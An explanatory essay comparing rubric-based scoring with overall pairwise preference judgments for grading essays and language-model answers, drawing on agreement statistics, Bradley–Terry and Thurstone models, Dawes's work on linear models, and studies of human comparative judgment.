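# Rubric scores and overall preference judgments: which format suits objective criteria and which suits subjective ones

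## The formats and the criteria being compared

Two common formats for grading open-ended work, such as a school essay or a chatbot's answer, are the rubric and the overall preference. A rubric is a written set of criteria, with points or levels for each and usually a rule for combining them. A criterion is one stated quality, such as "cites the correct statute" or "is warm in tone". In an overall preference judgment, the grader reads two answers to the same task and picks the better one. Teachers and examiners have used both formats for essays, and AI developers now use both to compare and train language models. The grader is often a language model too, in which case it is called a model judge. A popular rule of thumb is to score objective qualities directly and compare answers in pairs on subjective ones. This rule relies on several distinctions that are easy to confuse.

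Suppose a user writes that she is terrified because her dog ate a handful of grapes an hour ago, and asks whether he will be all right. The first answer says in two sentences that grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs and that she should call a vet now. The second opens with sympathy and remarks on how much she loves her dog, then gives her the false and dangerous assurance that a handful of grapes cannot hurt him and that she doesn't need to call anyone.

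A four-item rubric for this question might check whether the answer warns that grapes can poison dogs, tells the owner to call a vet, acknowledges her fear, and has a warm tone. The cold answer passes only the first two items, and the warm answer passes only the last two. With one point per item they tie, so someone has to decide how much warmth should count relative to accuracy. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar, harmless example about getting to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other picks a single option and uses at most 12 words. If the first two criteria carry a weight of 0.35 each and the last two 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes it lose by the same margin, and the list of criteria gives no reason to prefer either set of weights.

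If a judge is asked only which of the dog owner's two answers is better, a vet will immediately choose the cold one, but someone who has never heard that grapes are poisonous to dogs may well choose the other. Either way, the judge has weighed accuracy against warmth without recording how much each counted. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without stating the trade-off that the choice requires. Even with the criteria written out, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did this in 29.8% of 400 verified conflicts where the rubric left the trade-off open. A preference also doesn't show how good either answer is, since one would still have won if both had called grapes harmless.

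### Two choices, four formats

The rubric in this example is used to score one answer at a time on separate criteria, while the preference is a single overall verdict on two answers side by side. A holistic judgment is a verdict on the whole answer; analytic scoring means scoring each criterion separately and then combining the scores. Either can be done by pointwise scoring, which judges one answer on an absolute scale, or by pairwise preference, which compares two answers, so there are four possible formats.

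| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **One overall judgment** | How good is this answer, from 1 to 10? | Which answer is better? |
| **Separate criteria** | Does this answer tell the owner to call a vet? Is it warm? | Which answer is more accurate? Which is warmer? |

Discussions of evaluation formats often leave out pairwise comparison on individual criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) names three formats: pairwise comparison, direct assessment on a numeric scale, and yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) sort rubrics into holistic, analytic and "atomic" ones, which consist of minimal yes-or-no items. They classify MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chatbot questions, as holistic and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations,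 as atomic. Their structural scheme does not distinguish absolute from comparative judgment, although the MT-Bench team collected both direct scores and pairwise verdicts.

Yet evaluators do compare answers one criterion at a time. In *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut had 27 judges evaluate 300 scripts from an Austrian school examination in English. In one condition, the judges were shown two scripts and told to "Choose the better response". In another, they compared each pair on task achievement, on coherence and cohesion, on grammar, or on vocabulary, the same four dimensions that the official examiners had scored analytically. For MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers, four annotators judged each of 10,461 pairs and recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, according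 to *ResponseRank* (2025). Model judges can also compare answers by criterion. The prompt in *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of software that maintains technical documentation, requires a choice of A, B or tie on actionability, then on completeness, then overall. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), a rule outside the judge combines the criterion-level preferences.

Keeping the two choices apart matters because a benefit may come from only one of them. Graders differ in severity, and Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, point out that pairwise comparison removes this source of variation, since a harsh marker and a lenient one can still pick the same winner. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, can turn many such comparisons into a quality ranking, a method researchers call comparative judgment. But pairwise comparison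 should remove differences in severity just as well when graders judge a single criterion, such as warmth, as when they judge overall quality. If a study finds that overall preferences beat rubric scores, the reason may be either the side-by-side comparison or the use of a single overall verdict.

### From word count to tone

A criterion is objective when a check that competent judges accept can settle the verdict, and subjective when competent, informed judges can disagree without any of them being wrong. Most criteria of interest lie somewhere between these extremes.

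Word count is the most objective of these criteria, since software can do the counting once someone has decided how to treat hyphens. Factual accuracy comes next. A judge who believes that grapes are safe for dogs is mistaken, though other claims rest on disputed evidence or are too vague to check. Completeness is slightly more subjective because it depends on what the reader needed. Two vets could reasonably differ on whether the cold answer should have listed symptoms to watch for, but a list of required points would remove most of the difference. Honesty is harder to place. A judge can check whether an answer asserts something that its own sources contradict, but deciding whether a true and selective account misleads takes judgment. Empathy is also partly checkable, since a judge can see whether the answer mentions the owner's fear, but a stock phrase of sympathy would pass that check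 and leave many readers unmoved. Tone is the most subjective, because people differ in what strikes them as warm and no further evidence about the answer will resolve their disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to take the second definition seriously and not to treat every disagreement as a mistake. It examined cases in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another collection of human ratings, where annotators had favored different answers. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, and a case could have several causes.

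The wording of a criterion can make it more objective or more subjective. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long business tasks, contrasts two questions about an agent that turns designs into code. Anyone can verify in the transcript whether the agent created a certain file before writing components, but whether it "demonstrated good planning" is open to interpretation. The file question doesn't fully test planning, however, since an agent can create the file early and still plan badly. Rewording also has practical limits. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model tried to match 75 sub-criteria from three datasets to four kinds of automatic check, and matched none. A better editor or more checks might have produced some matches, but rubrics for open-ended answers evidently contain few items as simple as a word count.

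Judges should agree more on objective criteria than on subjective ones. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two systems for answering questions about research papers. Its two model judges agreed most on whether an answer drew on at least two papers, the one criterion with a countable definition, and least on the most holistic criterion. With 26 scored answers per criterion, this evidence is only suggestive.

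### The rule of thumb

The best-known statement of the rule is in the engineer Eugene Yan's 2024 essay *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, which draws on about two dozen papers. Yan recommends direct scoring for objective assessments, such as judging faithfulness to a source text or detecting policy violations like toxicity. He recommends pairwise comparison for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness.

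His argument for using direct scoring on objective criteria is mostly logical. A summary is either faithful to its source or not, and the better of two summaries may still be flawed. Direct scoring also doesn't require a second answer. He uses evidence to support pairwise comparisons for subjective criteria, writing that they give more stable results and bring model judges closer to human annotators. He adds that his summary of the advice may be oversimplified.

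One of the papers he reviews, *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), bears directly on the difference between criteria. Four language models of that time judged summaries and stories on named aspects, first by scoring each text and then by comparing texts in pairs. The study measured how well the resulting rankings matched human scores, with 1 being a perfect match. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, comparison raised the match from 0.57 to 0.67 for informativeness in news summaries and from 0.35 to 0.44 for coherence in stories. For factual consistency, the match hardly changed with GPT-4-turbo, from 0.46 to 0.47, and fell from 0.49 to 0.45 with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

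Yan suspects that consistency gained so little because it is more objective. Liu and colleagues explain it differently. Human annotators had given 86.7% of those summaries the top score of 5 for consistency, so most pairs held no difference for a judge to find. The numbers fit both explanations. But GPT-4-turbo's result on the fluency of news summaries fits the rule poorly, since it gained nothing there (0.60 either way) and fluency is surely more a matter of taste than informativeness is.

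In November 2025 Yan restated the rule in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommending pass or fail for objective criteria and win, lose or tie for subjective ones. His example of a subjective criterion is whether one summary is more concise than another, and he advises using a separate evaluator for each criterion. As he applies it, then, the rule is a way to choose between the two cells in the bottom row of the grid. He does not recommend replacing a rubric with one overall preference, though the rule is easy to read that way. If the rule is right, the advantage of comparing answers over scoring them should grow as criteria become more subjective, when the answers and judges are the same.

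### What "more reliable" can mean

A format might reduce one kind of variation in verdicts without reducing another. Run-to-run variation occurs when one judge gives different verdicts on the same item at different times. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a model judge gave three verdicts on each combination of prompt, answer and criterion, and any two of them matched about 95% of the time. Stable verdicts don't guarantee consistent reasoning, however. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that verdicts on whether outputs followed instructions were more than 99% stable across repeated runs, but for some criteria, such as estimates of word count, the reasons behind them were only about 19% to 35% stable.

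Between-judge variation occurs when different judges give different verdicts on the same item. *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 criterion verdicts. The two agreed on 78.5% of them, though each may have been perfectly consistent when judging the same item again.

The judge-human gap is how much less a model judge agrees with people than people agree with one another. It can be negative. According to Yan's 2024 essay, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons with ties excluded, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Greater agreement among model judges doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but not with people.

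### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the figure used in most of these examples, is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read, but it includes matches that would have occurred by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but is calculated from disagreement. It works with any number of judges, with missing verdicts, and with either categories or numeric scores.

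For numeric scores, the intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation reflects differences between the answers rather than differences between judges and noise. Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis (2024), in *Guidelines for the Validation of Writing Assessment in Intervention Studies*, recommend it as an indicator of how far scores generalize across raters. Rank correlation, measured by Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, depends only on the order of the scores, so it is still 1 if one judge gives every answer two points less than another does.

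A worked case shows how far percent agreement and kappa can part. Two judges each pass 190 of 200 answers, which is 95%. They both pass 185 of them, both fail 5, and split on the remaining 10, so they agree on 95%. If each had passed 95% at random, both would have passed an answer with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 and both would have failed it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore already 0.905, and

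κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47.

If each judge had passed only half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and models judge literary style, warns that kappa is sensitive to base rates. Verbal labels for kappa are little help, because Yan's 2024 essay calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 moderate agreement, while his 2025 piece calls almost the same range substantial.

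The effect can distort comparisons between criteria. Nearly all competent answers pass an easy objective check, while they may divide evenly on warmth. Kappa can then be lower for the objective criterion even when judges disagree on it less often. Comparing kappa across datasets is riskier still. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.389 for HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and 0.268 for MultiPref, whose annotators compared answers in pairs. This difference is weak evidence in favor of scores, because the prompts, answers and annotators also differed.

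## What each format measures in theory

Rubric scores and preference rankings both estimate quality from fallible verdicts. Each has a simple mathematical form, so we can work out which errors it should remove and which it should leave in place.

### The rubric score as a weighted sum

Most rubrics for AI answers add up points. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of an answer as

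R = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ).

Here m is the number of criteria, zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1. If the judge gives a probability that the answer meets criterion j, that probability replaces zⱼ. The formula can also include a penalty for a mistake if the penalty is rewritten as a criterion that the answer meets by avoiding the mistake.

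One of Xie and colleagues' datasets gives mandatory requirements a weight of 3 and softer qualities a weight of 1. Suppose the rubric for the dog owner's question treats the poison warning and the advice to call a vet as mandatory. The cold answer scores 6/8 = 0.75 and the warm one 2/8 = 0.25, so they no longer tie. But minor merits can still make up for a serious failure under this formula. If the rubric had four soft items, an answer that met all four but left out the warning would outscore one that gave the warning but met none of the four.

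### From choices to a scale

A preference has no such formula built in, so turning many preferences into a scale requires a model of how people choose. The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied one in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he assumed that the same specimen of handwriting looks better on some occasions than on others, and that these impressions follow a bell curve around a typical value. His law is

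S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of the two specimens, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make. The correlation r is positive if both specimens tend to look better than usual at the same moment. x₁₂ is the share of judgments that favor specimen 1, converted to standard deviations on the normal curve. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions vary equally (σ₁ = σ₂ = 1) and independently (r = 0), so the distance is 1.41 times x₁₂. If judges prefer one answer to another 76% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the two answers are about one unit apart.

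The Bradley–Terry model uses a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate with. It gives each answer a positive strength v, and

P(i beats j) = vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ).

Suppose 12 judges compare each pair among answers A, B and C. A beats B by 8 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 4, and A beats C by 9 to 3, so A has 17 wins, B has 12 and C has 7. The best-fitting strengths make each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

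B's strength can be set to 1. B won exactly half of its 24 comparisons, and the formula gives that result only if A's strength is some number ρ and C's is 1/ρ. A's expected wins are then 12 × [ρ/(ρ + 1) + ρ²/(ρ² + 1)], which must equal the 17 wins observed. The solution is about 1.83 (ρ = 1.8 gives 16.9 wins and ρ = 2 gives 17.6), so the strengths of A, B and C are 1.83, 1 and 0.55. The fitted model has A beating B 65% of the time and C 77% of the time, close to the observed 67% and 75%.

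Multiplying all three strengths by ten would leave these probabilities unchanged. The strengths are therefore only relative, and no fixed value marks the point where an answer becomes good enough.

### When comparing beats scoring

A score can be split into three parts:

s = q + b + e,

where q is the quality of the answer, b is the rater's personal leniency, and e is noise that changes from one judgment to the next. If different raters score two answers, the difference between the scores includes the difference in their leniency, but if one rater compares both, b cancels. Thurstone described a similar effect within one person: someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which is one reason why r can be positive.

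A comparison shows which answer seemed better but not by how much. Whether it is still more informative than separate scores depends on how much raters differ in leniency. Suppose the budget covers two readings, so either two raters score one answer each or one rater compares both. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 2σ_b² + 2σ_e², where σ_b is the spread of leniency and σ_e is the spread of the noise. Using one rater for the comparison removes the first term. But recording only the winner preserves 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the size of the gap when the answers are nearly equal, and only about 13% when they are so far apart that the better one wins 98% of the time.

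Assuming that the errors are normal and that comparing is as noisy as scoring, 100 comparisons locate the gap between two answers as precisely as the following numbers of scored pairs:

| Spread of leniency | Answers nearly equal | One answer clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 13 |
| Half the noise | 80 | 16 |
| Equal to the noise | 127 | 26 |
| Twice the noise | 318 | 66 |

For close pairs, comparing is better once the spread of raters' leniency exceeds about three-quarters of the noise. For lopsided pairs, leniency has to vary far more than that, although the winner is rarely in doubt. An easier way to remove the effect of leniency is to have the same rater score both answers and subtract one score from the other.

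Real raters differ by more than a constant. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) imagine that one reviewer's 0.2 means the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9. Correcting for such differences is hard. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores was generally harmful.

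Wang and Shah prove that reviewers' scores can contain useful information beyond their order, although many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer's ranking contains a single paper, so a method based on rankings can only guess which paper is better. Always choosing the paper with the higher score can also do no better than guessing, since one reviewer may be so lenient that the paper he scores always wins.

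Wang and Shah choose the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The gap is 0.8 if the lenient reviewer gets the better paper and 0.4 if he gets the worse one. With one of the rules they suggest, the method picks the better paper 54% of the time. That is only slightly better than guessing, but the method is guaranteed to beat guessing for any pair of reviewers who each score better papers higher. This does not show that scoring beats having one reviewer read both papers, since a reviewer who made no errors would then always pick the better one.

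### Measuring the noise in each format

The calculation above assumed that comparing is as noisy as scoring. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested that assumption in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, randomly assigned to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers turned the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had scored higher. Five of the tasks had correct answers, and for these the error is the share of wrong choices. The other two tasks were judging the relevance of search results and the quality of advertising taglines, and for these the error is the share of choices on which workers disagreed with one another.

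A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives different figures for several of the same tasks:

| Task | Comparing, 2014 | Scoring, 2014 | Comparing, 2015 | Scoring, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
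| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |

Comparing produced fewer errors on every task with a correct answer. It made almost no difference in either version of the tagline task, which was the closest to a judgment of tone. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the rule of thumb, though two subjective tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

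Differences in leniency between workers can't explain the gains, because the study compared each worker's scores with other scores by the same worker. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Comparing was also faster than scoring on all seven tasks, perhaps partly because a worker gives one answer per pair instead of two.

The 2014 paper also contains a theorem on the worst-case error of the best possible estimation method when n judgments are spread evenly among d items. With scores, the average squared error per item is dσ_c²/n, where σ_c is the noise in a score. With comparisons under Thurstone's model, it is between 0.0008κ·dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²)·dσ_o²/n, where σ_o is the noise in a comparison. The quantity κ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items get further apart relative to the noise.

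Both errors depend on d and n in the same way, so collecting more data does not change which format is better. Only the noise levels and the spread of the items matter. The theorem is little help in finding the threshold, because even at κ = 1/4 the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues more usefully recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

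They also combined the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times. For the misspelled words, where the two formats were about equally noisy, scores gave a slightly smaller squared error (0.350 against 0.358), but comparisons recovered the order of the paragraphs better, with a Kendall's tau of 0.28 against 0.13. The better format can therefore depend on whether the evaluator needs amounts or just an order.

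### Averaging over criteria

Splitting a judgment into several criteria has a different advantage. Suppose each of K criterion verdicts has noise with variance σ², and the errors in any two of them have correlation r. The sum of the errors has a variance of Kσ² + K(K − 1)rσ². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

Averaging scores on six criteria leaves 0.17 of the error variance of a single score if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it leaves 0.58, and even averaging 100 criteria would leave just over half. Errors can be correlated because of the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. For example, a judge who has decided that an answer is bad may lower all six scores for the same reason.

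The formula also makes the rubric look better than it is, because it treats one overall verdict as no better than a verdict on one criterion. A careful reader may combine several impressions before giving an overall verdict, and an evaluator could average six people's overall verdicts instead of using a rubric.

Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on 90.9% of criterion verdicts, weighted by importance, and on the better answer in 96.0% of 50 pairs. The higher agreement on the better answer fits the idea that errors partly cancel when a rubric adds up its verdicts, but the researchers had picked only pairs to which GPT-4o gave different scores, which made that agreement easier.

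### The missing criterion

Averaging scores across judges doesn't correct for a criterion missing from the rubric. A third answer to the dog owner might warn her that grapes are poisonous, tell her to call a vet, acknowledge her fear and stay warm throughout, but also advise her to make the dog vomit by feeding him salt, which can itself be fatal. It would get full marks on all four rubric items, even if a hundred more judges scored it.

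The expected squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias. An unbiased overall verdict with a variance of 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 1. Averaging six independent criterion verdicts reduces the variance to 0.17, but if a missing criterion shifts the score by one unit, the expected squared error is 1.17. With ten independent judges, the overall verdict's error falls to 0.10, while the rubric's falls only to 1.02. The bias affects ranking only when the answers differ in the quality the rubric omits, and an overall verdict avoids the bias only if the judge notices that quality.

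Rubrics can lose important criteria in practice. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o condense existing rubrics to six items each, then checked 50 of the condensed rubrics by hand and found that three had lost an important requirement. One of the three, for a browser game in the style of Rocket League, in which cars play football, kept items on code structure and usability but dropped the explicit requirement for the core game mechanics.

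### What each format cannot express

If the same rubric is used to score two answers, the scores imply a preference for the answer with the higher score. Xie and colleagues point out that a preference does not imply the scores, because it doesn't show which criteria the answers met or whether either was good enough.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) models a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality. Comparisons between real items don't show where that neutral point lies, so decisions that depend on a threshold need ratings or some other fixed reference. The model learns from both ratings and comparisons, and the paper identifies a setting where collecting both works better than spending the same budget on either one, namely when the order of the best items matters most and the comparisons concentrate on those items.

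Preference judgments also do not show how much an improvement matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only preferences can always find the best available model, because the data do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

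A plain choice between two answers doesn't record how much better one is than the other. One study therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, which took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, though some advantage was likely because the test was to predict the annotators' stated amounts. Rubric scores have a similar problem, because a loss of 0.25 on a trivia question looks the same as a loss of 0.25 on a medical question unless someone weights the questions as well as the criteria.

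Rubrics can also fail to distinguish between good answers. In Xie and colleagues' data, 486 of 1,042 answers written by a small model that had not seen the rubric received the maximum score. Some of those answers were presumably better than others, and a judge comparing them side by side could have picked out the better ones.

Comparing answers on separate criteria creates a problem of its own. Suppose a judge ranks three answers as follows:

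| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Warmth | C | A | B |

A judge comparing three answers may find that A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and warmth. Each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by two criteria to one, so there is no best answer, even though the judge was consistent on every criterion. Giving the criteria unequal weights does not break this cycle unless one of them carries at least half of the total weight. The same cycle can arise with three judges who each give one overall ranking.

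A Bradley–Terry model would assign A, B and C equal strengths, so its output wouldn't show the cycle. Additive scores can't form a cycle because numbers are ordered. They avoid one by including the size of the difference on each criterion, which is lost when only wins are counted.

### Simple sums against expert judgment

The best-known argument for adding up separate criteria comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes reviewed studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, such as test scores and grades. He compared their predictions with those of two formulas. One used regression to find the best weights, and the other put the variables on a common scale and added them with equal weights. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome. The regression figures come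 from data that had not been used to set the weights.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and regression three times out of four. The faculty ratings are the weakest evidence against human judgment because the admissions committee's figure is based on only 23 students. Daniel Kahneman later endorsed the general conclusion, writing that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as regression does (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*).

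Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

Separating the criteria also lets different people contribute what they know best. During a dispute in Denver over which bullets police should use, researchers asked policymakers to name the qualities that mattered and ballistics experts to rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally, and the city adopted a bullet that was more effective and less likely to injure than the old one. A vet and a dog owner could divide a rubric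 similarly.

The argument depends on someone picking relevant variables and putting them on comparable scales. More of each variable also has to be better whatever the values of the others, and more reassurance isn't better when it is false. Finally, the variables shouldn't have a strong negative correlation. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are unrelated, so the choice of weights matters little. But the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50 if X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, and to zero if they have a correlation of −0.8. Brevity and completeness often conflict, and for such criteria the weights can determine which response scores higher.

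Dawes's studies also had an outcome, such as grades, for checking both the judges and the formula. A chatbot's answer often has no such outcome. If the aim is to find out which answer readers like, their overall preference is the outcome, and a sum of criteria is only a prediction of it.

### Predictions for objective and subjective criteria

The earlier equation for a score leaves out taste. Adding it gives

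s = q + b + t + e,

where t is how much more or less this rater likes this particular answer than other raters do, leniency aside. Comparing two answers removes b but not t. If two-thirds of people find answer A warmer than answer B, two randomly chosen judges will agree on the warmer answer only 56% of the time, however carefully they compare.

For an objective criterion with an accepted check, b and t should both be close to zero, so scoring should work at least as well as comparing. Comparing would produce many ties, since two answers that both cite the correct statute are equal on that criterion. But some objective quantities, like the areas of Shah and colleagues' circles, are hard to judge by eye. When raters can't measure them, comparing should help even though there is a correct answer.

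For subjective criteria, comparing answers should help when judges would rank them in the same order but use the scale differently, such as when one judge gives a friendly answer a 6 for warmth and another gives it an 8. It should help much less when judges disagree about which answer is warmer. As criteria become more subjective, the advantage of comparing will therefore grow only if differences in judges' leniency grow enough to outweigh both the growing differences in their taste and the information that comparisons discard.

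Separate criteria should work best when the list is complete and the scoring errors are nearly independent, which is easier to achieve for checkable facts. Tone is harder to break into parts, and scores for those parts are probably more prone to the halo effect, so an overall verdict should be at less of a disadvantage for tone and may work better than separate criteria.

An experiment could separate leniency from the other effects by having the same judges both score and compare the same answers. Subtracting a judge's score for one answer from the same judge's score for another gives an implied preference and cancels any constant leniency. If these implied preferences agree across judges as well as the direct comparisons do, and better than the raw scores, then leniency was the main problem and side-by-side reading adds little. If the direct comparisons agree better than the implied preferences,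 then seeing two answers together changes how people judge them.

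## Studies of human graders

Benton and Gallacher (2018) ran an experiment close to the one described above in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* They used 150 essays from a national English exam for 16-year-olds. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay out of 40, and 16 others had compared the essays in random pairs. Benton and Gallacher replaced each real comparison with one inferred from the marks a single examiner had given the same two essays, counting the higher mark as a win.

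They then checked how well each method's results correlated with the students' English language coursework and their English literature results. "Adjusted" marks are corrected for each examiner's leniency and use of the scale.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
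| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons inferred from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The inferred comparisons did about as well as the real ones, so reading the essays side by side had no measurable benefit. Adjusting the single marks closed a third to a half of the gap between one mark and the real comparisons. The rest came from collecting 13 judgments per essay instead of one. Two adjusted marks did at least as well as the comparisons and took about 60% as long.

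The marking times are rough because they come from a questionnaire, and with at most 128 students, the smaller differences could be due to chance. But unlike the 17 markers, the examiners who compared essays had marked this exam before, which should have favored comparison. Comparing helped Shah and colleagues' online workers much more with circles than with advertising taglines, which are more like essays.

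### Why the reliability figures are so high

Advocates of comparative judgment often cite its reliability, usually measured by scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the final scale reflects real differences between the items. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a value of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. They used adaptive pairing, which Pollitt described the same year in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. Software uses earlier results to pair essays of similar quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one gives little new information.

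Adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability statistic. Bramley and Wheadon's simulations in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) produced values above 0.8 from random data. One likely reason is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck then mostly faces other early winners, so it can stay near the top while winning only half the time. A separate group of examiners compared Benton and Gallacher's 150 essays using adaptive pairing. The reported reliability was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairs, but the adaptive results predicted the students' other marks slightly less well.

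A 2019 meta-analysis of comparative judgement by Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.9 required 26 to 37 comparisons per item. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analyzed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

Any such figure describes many judgments combined, so it is misleading to set it beside the agreement between two single markers. If two markers' scores have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, the average of k markers has a reliability of

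R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Even if individual markers' scores correlate at only 0.61, the average of ten markers' scores would have a reliability of 0.94. Much of the apparent advantage of comparative judgment over marking could therefore come from pooling several people's judgments.

Pooling judgments also increases grading time. In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, Steedle and Ferrara (2016) found that judges took 94 seconds per comparison and 119 seconds per rubric score. But for reliability to exceed 0.80, each essay had to appear in about nine comparisons. Since each comparison covers two essays, that is 4.5 comparisons, or about seven minutes, per essay. Three rubric scores would take about six minutes. The comparison results correlated slightly more strongly with a multiple-choice writing test than the rubric scores did.

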